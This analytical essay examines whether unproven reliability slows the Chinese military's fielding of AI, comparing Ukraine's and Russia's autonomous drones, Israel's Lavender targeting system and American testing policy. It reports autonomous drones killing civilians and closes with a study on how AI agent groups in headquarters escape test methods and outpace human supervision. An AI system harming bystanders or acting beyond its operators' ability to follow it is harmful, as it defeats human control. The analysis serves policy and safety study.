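The Zhiguan Cup is weak evidence against reliability being the binding constraint. Equipment management has plentiful records, and many errors in it do little harm, so unreliable algorithms should not slow AI adoption there much. Yet the PLA held the Cup, its first contest for such algorithms, only in December 2026. If AI has been slow to spread even in equipment management, the cause may be scattered records or incompatible software. However, the contest might be meant to improve tools that units already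 have.

The PLA can try almost anything in a three-month project and still keep most of it away from weapons. Poor reliability would explain this gap between experimentation and fielding, but so would difficulty connecting prototypes to the rest of the force. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know why projects end. Tenders record only the start of projects, and the newspaper's reports from units are mostly success stories. The failure they describe in the most detail is a dull history video. If a brigade rejected a targeting system after a bad trial, the rejection probably wouldn't appear in either source.

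## What else could be holding the PLA back?

A PLA unit can have working AI software and still lack a useful system. It may not have the data link to feed the system or the processor to run it, or its commander may lack the authority to act on the system's advice. Good test results don't remove these obstacles, though knowing how to test can help an army find some of them and work around others.

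### Combat data

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and the PLA has few from real battles. Its last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that the PLA's air force played a minimal part in that war and last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading Chinese defence journal in 2026 that the PLA must collect huge amounts of data on combat operations. Bloomberg described the article in a story that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA carried in August.

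Exercises are the obvious substitute for combat data, but many follow a script, and Ma reports that Chinese studies have dismissed heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". If every pilot flies the same approach, the software can learn only that approach, even from a thousand recorded flights. Some PLA records also exist only on paper, and one service may be unable to use another's data until the two agree on a format.

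Simulators can produce data too. Nouwens (2025) argues in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that better simulation would train troops who have never fought while generating data for a future AI "command brain". But simulated enemies behave as the programmers expect, so the data may leave out whatever a real enemy would do differently.

The data shortage is probably less severe for some tasks, such as identifying ships, than for others, such as identifying tanks under fire. A Chinese naval task force recently completed a 378-day deployment to the Gulf of Aden, the navy's longest there, according to Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*. A ship's sensors can record many foreign vessels on such a voyage.

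Knowing how to assure AI systems would ease this constraint only a little, since it cannot supply images of a war that has not happened. Testing also takes scarce examples away from training. If the PLA had 500 usable images of a rare enemy vehicle, showing that software recognises it 99% of the time would take at least 299 of them, leaving at most 201 for training.

### Advanced chips

Developers need powerful chips to train large models, and headquarters need some to run the models. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to a Bloomberg story on InternetUA. Two of the institutions that showed interest, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", an elite group that helps the PLA.

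Seeking foreign chips that are under US export controls looks like a costly workaround, which is one sign of a binding constraint. But the story concerns what the laboratories sought, and a chip shortage in a laboratory limits research first. It might delay fielding only years later, or never if researchers can make do with Chinese chips.

Many systems in the field need much less computing power. Zeng and Zheng, writing in PLA Daily, want large models in the rear and compact ones at the front. Engineers could make the compact ones by training a small model to imitate a large one, storing a large model's numbers less precisely, or removing parts of it.

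Assurance knowledge would help with this compression. A compact model may keep its average score but lose the ability to recognise rare vehicles, and good tests would catch the loss before a unit relied on the model. Assurance knowledge would not help a laboratory get the thousands of chips it needs to train a model. A chip shortage could even slow testing, because simulating thousands of sorties also takes computing time.

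### Sensors, data links and integration

Zeng and Zheng want the PLA to connect its sensors, command posts and weapons through a single architecture, so that engineers can develop an algorithm once and use it on any platform. Their proposal suggests that engineers often have to adapt each algorithm separately for each platform. With 20 algorithms and 30 kinds of platform, that could mean up to 600 adaptations. With a common interface, they would need to adapt each algorithm and each platform only once, for a total of 50 adaptations.

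Better software also cannot help if the sensors do not detect the target. In a November 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles heel" of the Chinese navy. They say it has been slow to develop modern platforms and techniques for detecting submarines. The PLA has sought software that recognises submarines by sound, but it would be of little use without microphones close enough to pick up the sound.

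Testing can separate software problems from sensor problems. If the software recognises submarines in good recordings but misses them at sea, the navy should spend money on sensors. Engineers can also test whether a product follows a common interface standard, but someone first has to make the services adopt that standard, and borrowing another country's test methods does not give an army the power to do that.

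### Doctrine and organisation

In October 2026 PLA Daily published *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), which argued that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat power. It said the effect of muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons on war depended on how armies organised, fought and commanded, as well as on the technology itself.

A brigade that receives an AI planning tool also needs people who can run it, staff procedures that use its output, and a rule about who is responsible for its mistakes. *The People's Liberation Army* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that China's ability to build and deploy hardware may be outpacing its leadership, training and doctrine. It adds that Xi blames these weaknesses on too little political education and wants more political training. Such training would not teach staff officers when to doubt a planning tool.

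Test results would help doctrine writers, who need to know when soldiers can rely on a system. If tests showed that a recogniser fails in fog, the writers could instruct crews to switch to manual control in fog. The PLA would still have to write the manual, train the crews and create the posts.

### Commanders, commissars and purges

Jones and colleagues studied the whole PLA, not just its use of AI. They relied partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They judge that China has improved in almost every area, but that command problems and corruption could weaken it in a war.

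A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party. Heath, a RAND researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, says that the two have equal authority and that this impairs decision-making. Jones and colleagues see a risk of disagreement and confusion in combat, with less initiative and slower responses. But T2COM (2025), a US Army command, credits the arrangement with cohesion, accountability and quick responses to soldiers' problems in the PLA's ground force.

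Shared command reduces the value of AI that speeds up staff work. Suppose a staff takes 40 minutes to draft a plan, and the commander and commissar take another 30 to agree on it. Software that drafts the plan in five minutes cuts the total from 70 minutes to 35. Even faster software would save at most another five minutes, and proving the software reliable would shorten the discussion only if the two officers were discussing doubts about it. Party leaders value shared command because it reinforces their control, so they are unlikely to give it up for faster planning.

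The purges have removed many of the people who would have to decide how the PLA uses AI. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim writes that this left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field, on the commission. Morris and colleagues report that in October the Party ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers. The scholar M. Taylor Fravel writes in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that the removals extend beyond the commission to the entire PLA leadership.

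According to Ma, the CSIS study describes a culture in which one mistake can end a career, and says the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on centralised decisions. An officer in that culture has good reason not to be the first to rely on a new AI system. By the earlier arithmetic, if the risk to an officer's career makes a failure 19 times as bad as a success is good, they should require a 95% success rate.

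Assurance knowledge could help a cautious officer more than it would help a bolder one. A trusted certificate gives evidence that the system works, and the officer can also cite it if the system fails. Command culture and distrust of AI can therefore reinforce each other, and better testing might ease both, but only if the officer's superiors accept the certificate as an excuse.

### When the test report is false

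Jones and colleagues write that the effects of corruption include defective weapons, false training certificates, invented logistics and maintenance records, and falsified evaluation and proficiency reports. The problem is not new, as Chan's older article, *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war*, describes inspections to root out false training data. CLAWS (2026), an Indian think tank, cites a 2023 PLA Daily article about units that copied their year-end summaries from previous years. This is laziness rather than fraud, but it also leaves headquarters with a false picture.

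False reports can cancel most of the benefit of a good test. In the earlier example, half of the 100 designs succeed 95% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, and the test allows two failures in 20 trials. Suppose officials turn half of the failing reports into passes. The table gives the average success rate of the designs with passing reports, and includes a hypothetical perfect test for comparison.

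| Test method | Honest reports | Half of the failures reported as passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, up to two failures allowed | 94% | 86% |
| Perfect test | 95% | 87% |

Replacing the ordinary test with a perfect one adds one percentage point, while honest reporting adds eight. A commander who requires a 90% success rate and knows how common the cheating is would field none of the designs, even after the perfect test. This army lacks honest reporting, which it cannot get by borrowing test methods.

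A commander who believes the reports would field 74 designs after the ordinary test, about 26 of them weak, but would field only 48 if the reports were honest. Corruption can therefore increase the number of AI systems in use while lowering their overall quality. It holds back fielding only once commanders learn to discount the reports.

Some assurance tools make cheating harder. Software can record trials automatically, testers can keep their questions secret, and an independent team can repeat a random sample of tests. If a test centre has falsified ten reports and inspectors repeat one test in ten, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones. But the inspectors must be honest, and a senior officer must be willing to act on bad news about a favoured project.

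No public evidence shows that PLA officials have falsified a trial of an AI system. The reports that Jones and colleagues mention may mostly concern people and units rather than software. Foreign pilots and sailors see how the PLA behaves in encounters at sea and in the air, but they seldom see what happens on its test ranges. Blasko said in earlier testimony to a US congressional commission that PLA units review their shortcomings after every major training event. He also thought that the PLA undoubtedly has a classified system for assessing units. If its assessments are honest, the leadership may know much more than the published complaints suggest.

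Specialists disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. In *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, Tirk (2026) describes a debate in which some think the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems, or that its role as the Party's final protector restricts it. Jones and colleagues examined the PLA's weaknesses because most other studies concentrate on its strengths. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) says the Pentagon found continued progress towards China's 2027 military goals despite the purges and investigations.

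China's record with other equipment also makes it harder to blame command and corruption for a general failure to field AI. The same armed forces, with the same commissars and corruption, have acquired stealth fighters, advanced missiles and a navy of more than 400 ships. AI may still be more vulnerable to corruption than ships are, because it depends more heavily on honest test reports. An inspector can see whether a ship floats, but cannot tell by looking at target-recognition software whether plywood decoy tanks will fool it.

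### Could distrust of officers speed up adoption?

Leaders who distrust their officers might want AI sooner and tolerate more mistakes from it, because they would compare it with the officer who would otherwise make the decision. Suppose a leader believes experienced commanders choose well 80% of the time and a planning tool does so 75% of the time. The leader has little reason to prefer the tool. If purges replace those commanders with others the leader rates at 65%, the same tool looks better, even though nobody has improved or tested it.

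CSET's researchers have suggested that distrust of officers could encourage the PLA to adopt decision support systems. Nouwens thinks that if high-level corruption continues, the leadership could seek AI for command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. Lim connects the purges and the embrace of AI more directly, seeing both as results of Xi's doubts about the army's competence. If these arguments are right, distrust of officers could make the leadership less reluctant to rely on AI, and the PLA might field AI for command before it had good evidence that the systems worked.

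Xi has removed most of the senior commanders, and in July 2026 he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies. Major General Zhu, in the article that InternetUA describes, wants AI to automate decisions in real time. These facts are well supported, but the idea that the purges are helping to drive the push for AI is conjecture. Xi was already urging the PLA towards intelligentization in 2017, so the recent purges cannot have started the campaign. As recently as December 2026, PLA Daily was still calling for stronger human skill in command.

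A leader worried about loyalty also has reasons to fear AI. The people who build and maintain the software may have political ambitions, and Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to using AI for command. The software would also depend on reports from officers the leader distrusts. If a brigade falsifies its maintenance records, a planning tool that relies on them will assign missions to vehicles that do not run.

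Distrust seems more likely to speed up AI that watches people than AI that replaces their judgement. The PLA already uses software to score pull-ups in fitness tests, where a human examiner might be lenient, and has sought software to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Neither example proves that distrust is the motive, since automation also saves time. The evidence would be stronger if AI reached senior headquarters and inspectors quickly while tools that help junior officers make their own decisions remained in trials.

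### Different limits for different uses

The PLA may face a different binding constraint in each kind of military AI, so a single answer for the whole force could be wrong for most of it. The judgements in the table are inferences from evidence that varies in quality.

| Use | Most plausible constraints | What assurance knowledge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Expendable drones working alone | Battlefield data, basic performance under jamming | Some help in finding weak points |
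| Drone swarms and mixed formations | Data links, common standards | Interface tests, if the services agree on standards |
| Targeting of moving forces | Sensors, data links, slow approval, unreliable recognition | Possibly a lot, once the other links work |
| High-level command | Dual command, false reports, scarce trustworthy data | Little without honest reporting |

For expendable drones, chips and command probably matter less than they do elsewhere. A compact model can run on a modest processor, and a commander who loses one cheap drone to an error can send another. But the software still has to find targets when the enemy jams the operator's radio, and the PLA has few recordings of real battles to train it on. Separate technical standards become a bigger obstacle once drones have to work with each other or with crewed vehicles.

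The case for reliability as the binding constraint is strongest in targeting, because an error can kill friendly soldiers or waste an expensive missile. But targeting also has the most other possible constraints. Jones and colleagues think the PLA could struggle in wartime to identify, engage and assess targets it had not planned for, and Ma reports that foreign observers consider its air force far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. Software that correctly identifies a missile launcher will not fix this if the image arrives after the launcher has moved, or if the crew must wait for a distant headquarters to approve the strike. The PLA would first need faster links and quicker approval. If crews still refused to fire on the software's advice, assurance knowledge could then raise fielding considerably.

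No foreign expert has solved the problem of testing AI for high-level command either. A headquarters may plan only one major war in a generation, so nobody can count how often its AI gives good advice in real wars. War games can supply some evidence if the players are free to embarrass their superiors. Nouwens finds that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled command the next development but still a distant one, and see reliability as one obstacle alongside political risk, bias, and a lack of talent and trustworthy data. Better test methods would help with reliability and perhaps with bias, but they would not determine whether Xi lets AI influence his generals or whether the generals tell him when it is wrong.

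## Do other militaries wait until AI is proven reliable?

Militaries do not always wait until AI is proven reliable. Ukraine and Russia have both sent AI-guided drones into battle that still missed often and sometimes failed outright. Israel reportedly accepted a tool for picking human targets that was wrong about one time in ten. The United States has published a great deal about trustworthy military AI, but its recent policy favours speed. How much proof these militaries required, and when, gives some idea of what the PLA might do.

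### Ukraine's jammed pilots

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. Jamming can break that link before the drone arrives. Both sides first connected pilots to drones with fibre-optic cable and then turned to AI, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College. The simplest form is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

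According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Crews could then often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a hit takes almost seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

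The figures come from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. The study counted strikes within a "reasonable radius" of the target as successful, and crews may have saved the better drones for easier attacks. But even if the true success rate were half the reported one, the software would still succeed about twice as often as a pilot whose signal is jammed.

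Ukrainian crews cared more about that comparison than about any fixed standard. A 75% success rate falls short of the 90% that the cautious commander in the earlier examples wanted, but it is very attractive to a crew whose other option succeeds 15% of the time.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes AI guidance as widespread. AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, with its forces using an average of more than 200,000 a month. It is unclear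 how many of these carry AI.

The technology spread in Ukraine partly because companies put the software on a small chip, sometimes with its own camera, and sell it as a module that fits many kinds of drone. The military classifies these modules separately from the drones, which speeds up buying them. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Volunteer groups such as Victory Drones have also helped lower the cost. By using modules, Ukraine avoided much of the integration problem that Zeng and Zheng describe in the PLA, where engineers may have to adapt an algorithm to each platform.

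Developers fix faults by retraining the models. The models and datasets are small, so developers can quickly update the software when Russian troops change their camouflage. Some of the data comes from the companies' own battlefield operations. The defence ministry also selects useful material from its larger collection and lets companies train on it in a protected environment. The average range at which drones recognise a target in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

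In early 2025 the main limits were technical. Sensors failed in harsh weather, and the software struggled to follow fast or camouflaged targets. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because AI was not yet good enough. The obstacle was therefore poor performance more than a lack of proof that the AI was reliable. In June 2025 *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by ISW, an American research group that follows the war, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target or retraining the model for new conditions.

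Target recognition has since improved. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) ("Found it, hit it, and no operator") quotes a speaker saying the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") reports that the Khartiia formation uses Bumblebee drones, which can attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

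Even so, Ukraine has been slower to let software choose what to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports an earlier "test" in which a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones. This caution fits the reliability argument, because choosing the wrong target may kill a civilian, whereas missing the right one usually wastes only the drone. But CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces want to keep ethical and strategic judgements in human hands, and better test results would not necessarily change that.

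### Russia's tests at the front

Volunteer engineers in garage workshops designed Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made largely of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts its initial price at about $300, rising to about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The Lancet, a more sophisticated drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

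All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have very simple AI guidance. The operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. The designers made the guidance more robust by limiting it to an easier task, so testers also have less to prove.

Another Russian drone, the V2U, has the much harder task of searching for targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer on board. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could communicate with them. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. Within a few months, therefore, Russia had removed the link that jammers could attack, which also meant that an operator could no longer correct the drone's mistakes.

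CSIS thinks the V2U is probably fully autonomous and that Russia has kept developing and using it despite civilian casualties. It cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked. But Russia had not yet removed the V2U's modems, so an operator could have been involved.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* ("Russia makes mass use of autonomous Molniya drones"), published by DSnews.ua on 3 July 2026, cited a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash as saying that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya there in large numbers. Three days later, one of these drones killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators found a cheap Nvidia computer holding terrain images for navigation, and code showing which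 kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise, but no antenna for an operator's signals.

Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where the drone picks a target, perhaps a propane tank. The drones did not perform reliably in this attack. Some failed to detonate, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the one that killed the civilians hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although New York Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other wrecks.

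Russia still wants evidence before it spends heavily, but it accepts evidence from combat where another military might require range tests. CSIS found that the state finances and mass-produces drones from informal workshops only after they prove themselves in battle. The Molniya received government money this way. Kronshtadt, a drone company that depends on state contracts, had been promoting AI-controlled swarms since 2021. CSIS found no sign that Russia ever used them in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

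Combat can supply a lot of evidence about reliability. If Ukrainian crews recorded the result of every flight by 10,000 AI drones and 75% succeeded, they would know the success rate to within about one percentage point. They would also have tested the drones against a real enemy in whatever weather occurred. The records would be imperfect, since a crew that loses its video link may not know why a drone missed. The army would also lose people and equipment that it would not lose on a test range. But an army at war learns about the reliability of its AI by fighting, even if it lacks a good testing system.

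Both armies can use that knowledge to improve their software. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, appears to have retrained its recognition software on larger and better datasets. Kronshtadt developed Mushtra-E, a system that automatically checks new images, retrains a drone's software and returns it to use. Although Russia lets combat decide which systems work, it apparently sees some use for formal approval, since a draft Russian strategy calls for a national certification regime for unmanned aircraft and autonomous systems.

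### An accepted error rate in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system for recommending people as targets, which six Israeli intelligence officers had described to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

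The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender to be about 90% accurate. The army then approved its wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If that account is right, the army did ask for assurance, and the result helped it field the system. A sample of 300 would put the accuracy between roughly 87% and 93%, which is precise enough for the decision. The standard is striking because a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. The check also compared the software with the judgement of analysts, who could be wrong themselves. It did not measure how many bystanders a strike on a correctly identified person would kill.

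The Israeli military disputed the account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The New York Times reported in April 2025, citing Israeli and American officials, that AI tools used in the war had sometimes led to mistaken identifications, wrongful arrests and civilian deaths. The 90% figure comes from the officers' account rather than from published test results.

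### American doubts and American haste

The best-known statement of the reliability argument comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created. It warned in 2021 that if AI systems routinely failed to work as designed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, and Congress would not fund them. The commission wanted "justified confidence", a phrase that Browne and Bailey later used. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose company Swift Beat now makes the Bumblebee drones that Khartiia flies. The warning makes sense for a military that can wait, but it is not a general rule, because crews in Ukraine adopted drones that missed a quarter of the time.

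Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, write that the US Department of Defense has been slow to adopt AI because it lacks flexible places to test it. Cashman and Milner serve in the US Air Force, and the others work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team tested an AI tool for recording network traffic during Cyber Yankee, a two-week National Guard exercise in which more than 300 people practised attacking and defending about 1,500 simulated computers.

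The tool kept up with the traffic it received, but the network connections that fed it were unreliable, so it sometimes received no data. Operators suggested new uses for it, and two software representatives were interested in adding it to their products. Finding the integration problem and winning over some potential users could both speed up fielding. But the exercise was a single trial of a tool that harms nobody when it fails. Cashman and colleagues do not measure how much the shortage of test sites has delayed the Pentagon.

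The clearest American example of distrust involves air combat. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Pentagon research programme in which test pilots could override an AI that flew combat manoeuvres. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The pilots needed evidence and practice, and a better model might not have helped. It could even have made matters worse if its tactics were less familiar. But this was an experiment, and nobody was deciding whether to put the system into squadrons.

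According to the same memo, the Department of Defense lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and the value of federal AI contracts rose by more than 1,200% between 2022 and 2023, mainly because of defence spending. The lack of benchmarks evidently did not stop the Pentagon from buying AI, though it may have affected how much of it reached units.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows how hard it can be to isolate reliability as the cause of a delay. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the systems were unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to make. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies.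 Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

A better test method might have exposed the fault in the boats sooner. It would not have made expensive drones cheaper, and it would have helped with the control software only by showing what was wrong. Poor reliability was one of the problems the newspaper listed, and it may not have been the largest.

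In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons, from 94 people to 46. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The smaller staff could delay systems that still need the office's approval. If officials waive or simplify that requirement, systems could reach units sooner but with less test evidence.

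The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favours fewer requirements and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect AI. It lists test and evaluation among the processes that can obstruct fielding, and a new board can waive requirements that are not written into law. The strategy also aims to make the newest commercial models available to the department within 30 days of public release. The strategy and the reliability argument share the premise that assurance slows fielding. But the Pentagon's remedy is to require less assurance, while the reliability argument implies that the Pentagon should learn to produce it faster.

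In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued that talk of an arms race with China was lowering safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They point out that society must decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can judge whether a system is safe enough. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target 10,000 times stricter. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI.

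Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, without a limit, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set their own standards. These groups use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely, so a system can appear to meet a standard that it would fail under the older definitions. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that this could weaken the United States against China, because an enemy could exploit the faults of hastily adopted AI.

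The paper rejects average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in ways that people do not. In Ukraine, by contrast, outperforming a pilot whose signal was jammed was reason enough to use the software, but the two positions concern different risks. Comparing hit rates is a fair way to judge which method destroys more lorries. It reveals little about the danger to bystanders, since a drone that loses its pilot usually crashes, while a drone that picks its own target may pick the wrong one. The paper argues about standards and does not measure accident rates, but the 2026 strategy and the cuts to the test office fit its prediction.

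### When the system under test is a group of agents

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods could support such a promise. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions the practices depend on. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight.

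| What existing tests assume | How agents in a headquarters can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can group similar behaviours and sample each group | Two proposed troop movements look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The system decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | New tools, agents or an ally's network join after approval |
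| Repeated trials are independent and drawn from a stable process | An early variation changes every later step, so two staffs get different plans from the same inputs |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The system's memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The system reorders priorities, and testers cannot tell sensible adaptation from a misread order |
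| Parts that work alone will work together | One agent's output becomes another's input, and sound parts can produce a bad whole |
| A person can supervise the system | The system acts too fast, or remembers too much, for the operator to follow |

The fourth assumption underlies the earlier rule that 299 successes in a row support a claim of 99% reliability. Suppose testers run 300 trials in 10 sessions of 30, and the agents remember what happened earlier in the same session. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials contain about as much information as

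300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent ones. An unbroken run of successes would then support a claim of only about 93%. Testers could restore independence by erasing the memory after every trial, but they would then be testing a different system from the one that a headquarters uses for months.

A system's memory also makes its test results go out of date. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that tracks ships at sea across officers' shifts. It passes on its own guesses along with sensor data, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. After a month those guesses may be shaping its behaviour, but because nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts the navy to test it again.

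Narrower claims are easier to support than the claim that a system gives good advice in war, which testers probably cannot show. They might show that it works within a defined set of missions, or measure how much its plans vary from run to run. Engineers could also add software that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agents propose. Testers can check the steps a system takes as well as its final answer, which would catch an agent that bases a good plan on an invented report. Richard and colleagues stress that even these claims depend on methods maturing. Some of the evidence can come only from use, so they treat approval as a decision that commanders must keep renewing and suggest giving test results an expiry date.

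Richard and colleagues ran no experiments for the study, and their conclusions come mostly from reasoning about how agents and test methods work. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems the study describes. The study also does not assess methods for testing human supervision, which it leaves to later work, though supervision is what militaries most often promise.

If the study is broadly right, the leading state has little finished knowledge to pass on about how to assure groups of AI agents. American testers could explain why familiar tests mislead, which might save another military some time or stop it from approving a bad system. But they could not share a proven way to certify a group of agents for a headquarters, because none seems to exist. Their knowledge of how to test older kinds of system, such as vehicle recognition and flight controllers, is much more complete.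 The United States has still started to build Agent Network, so the lack of a method has not stopped development, though it is too early to tell whether it will delay regular use.

### What sets the standard

The amount of reliability that a military demands seems to depend on the harm an error does, the urgency of the war and the price of the system. Earlier, the required success rate depended only on how bad a failure was compared with a success. Adding the price of a weapon that is used up in the attack gives

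p > (C + H) / (V + H)

where p is the success rate, V the value of a success, H the harm from a failure and C the price. The prices in the table are those that CSIS gives for the Molniya and the Lancet, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | V | H | C | Success rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone, harmless failures | $100,000 | 0 | $300 | 0.3% |
| Expensive drone, harmless failures | $100,000 | 0 | $50,000 | 50% |
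| Cheap drone, harmful failures | $100,000 | $900,000 | $300 | 90% |
| Cheap drone, harmful failures, desperate battle | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $300 | 47% |

A commander can accept very poor reliability if the system is cheap and its failures hurt nobody the commander cares about. Once a failure can do serious harm, the price hardly affects how reliable the system must be. The required reliability falls again in a desperate battle, because each success is worth more. The formula compares an attack with doing nothing, so a crew with a better alternative would require higher reliability.

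The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Ukraine spread terminal guidance quickly, since a failure usually means losing one drone, but was slower to let software choose targets. Russia kept using autonomous drones after they killed civilians, as a military would if it gave those deaths little weight. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, Israel accepted a 10% error rate soon after the October 2023 attack, when its leaders felt great urgency. Pilots in the American experiment were not in combat, and they took control from an AI that might have done better.

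These are only a few cases, and the pattern leaves out many differences between the countries, including law, public opinion and software quality. A formula is also easy to fit to decisions after they are made. A harder test would be a military that refused a cheap, harmless and useful system because nobody had proved it reliable. None of these cases is a clear example, though the American air-combat experiment comes closest.

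### What peacetime China might do

In a war, the PLA would probably field many AI systems that it now keeps in trials, particularly cheap drones. China has the industry to make these drones in large numbers, and jamming would give PLA commanders the same reason to use onboard guidance that it gave Ukrainian commanders. What the PLA fields now is therefore a poor guide to what it would use after a few months of fighting. For expendable drones, Ukraine's and Russia's experience is strong evidence that imperfect reliability need not be the binding constraint.

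The PLA might still not field such systems in peacetime. Its pilots are not losing drones to jamming every day, so an AI that succeeds 75% of the time solves no urgent problem for them. If a Chinese drone attacked a Philippine coastguard ship by mistake, it could also start a crisis that Beijing did not want, whereas the same mistake in the middle of a war might change little. Both differences would raise the PLA's standard for reliability, which could keep it from fielding a weapon that Russia would use immediately.

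The absence of AI weapons from PLA units therefore has at least two explanations. The PLA may have tried them and found them too unreliable, or it may have no pressing need for them yet. Better testing would speed fielding in the first case but do little in the second.

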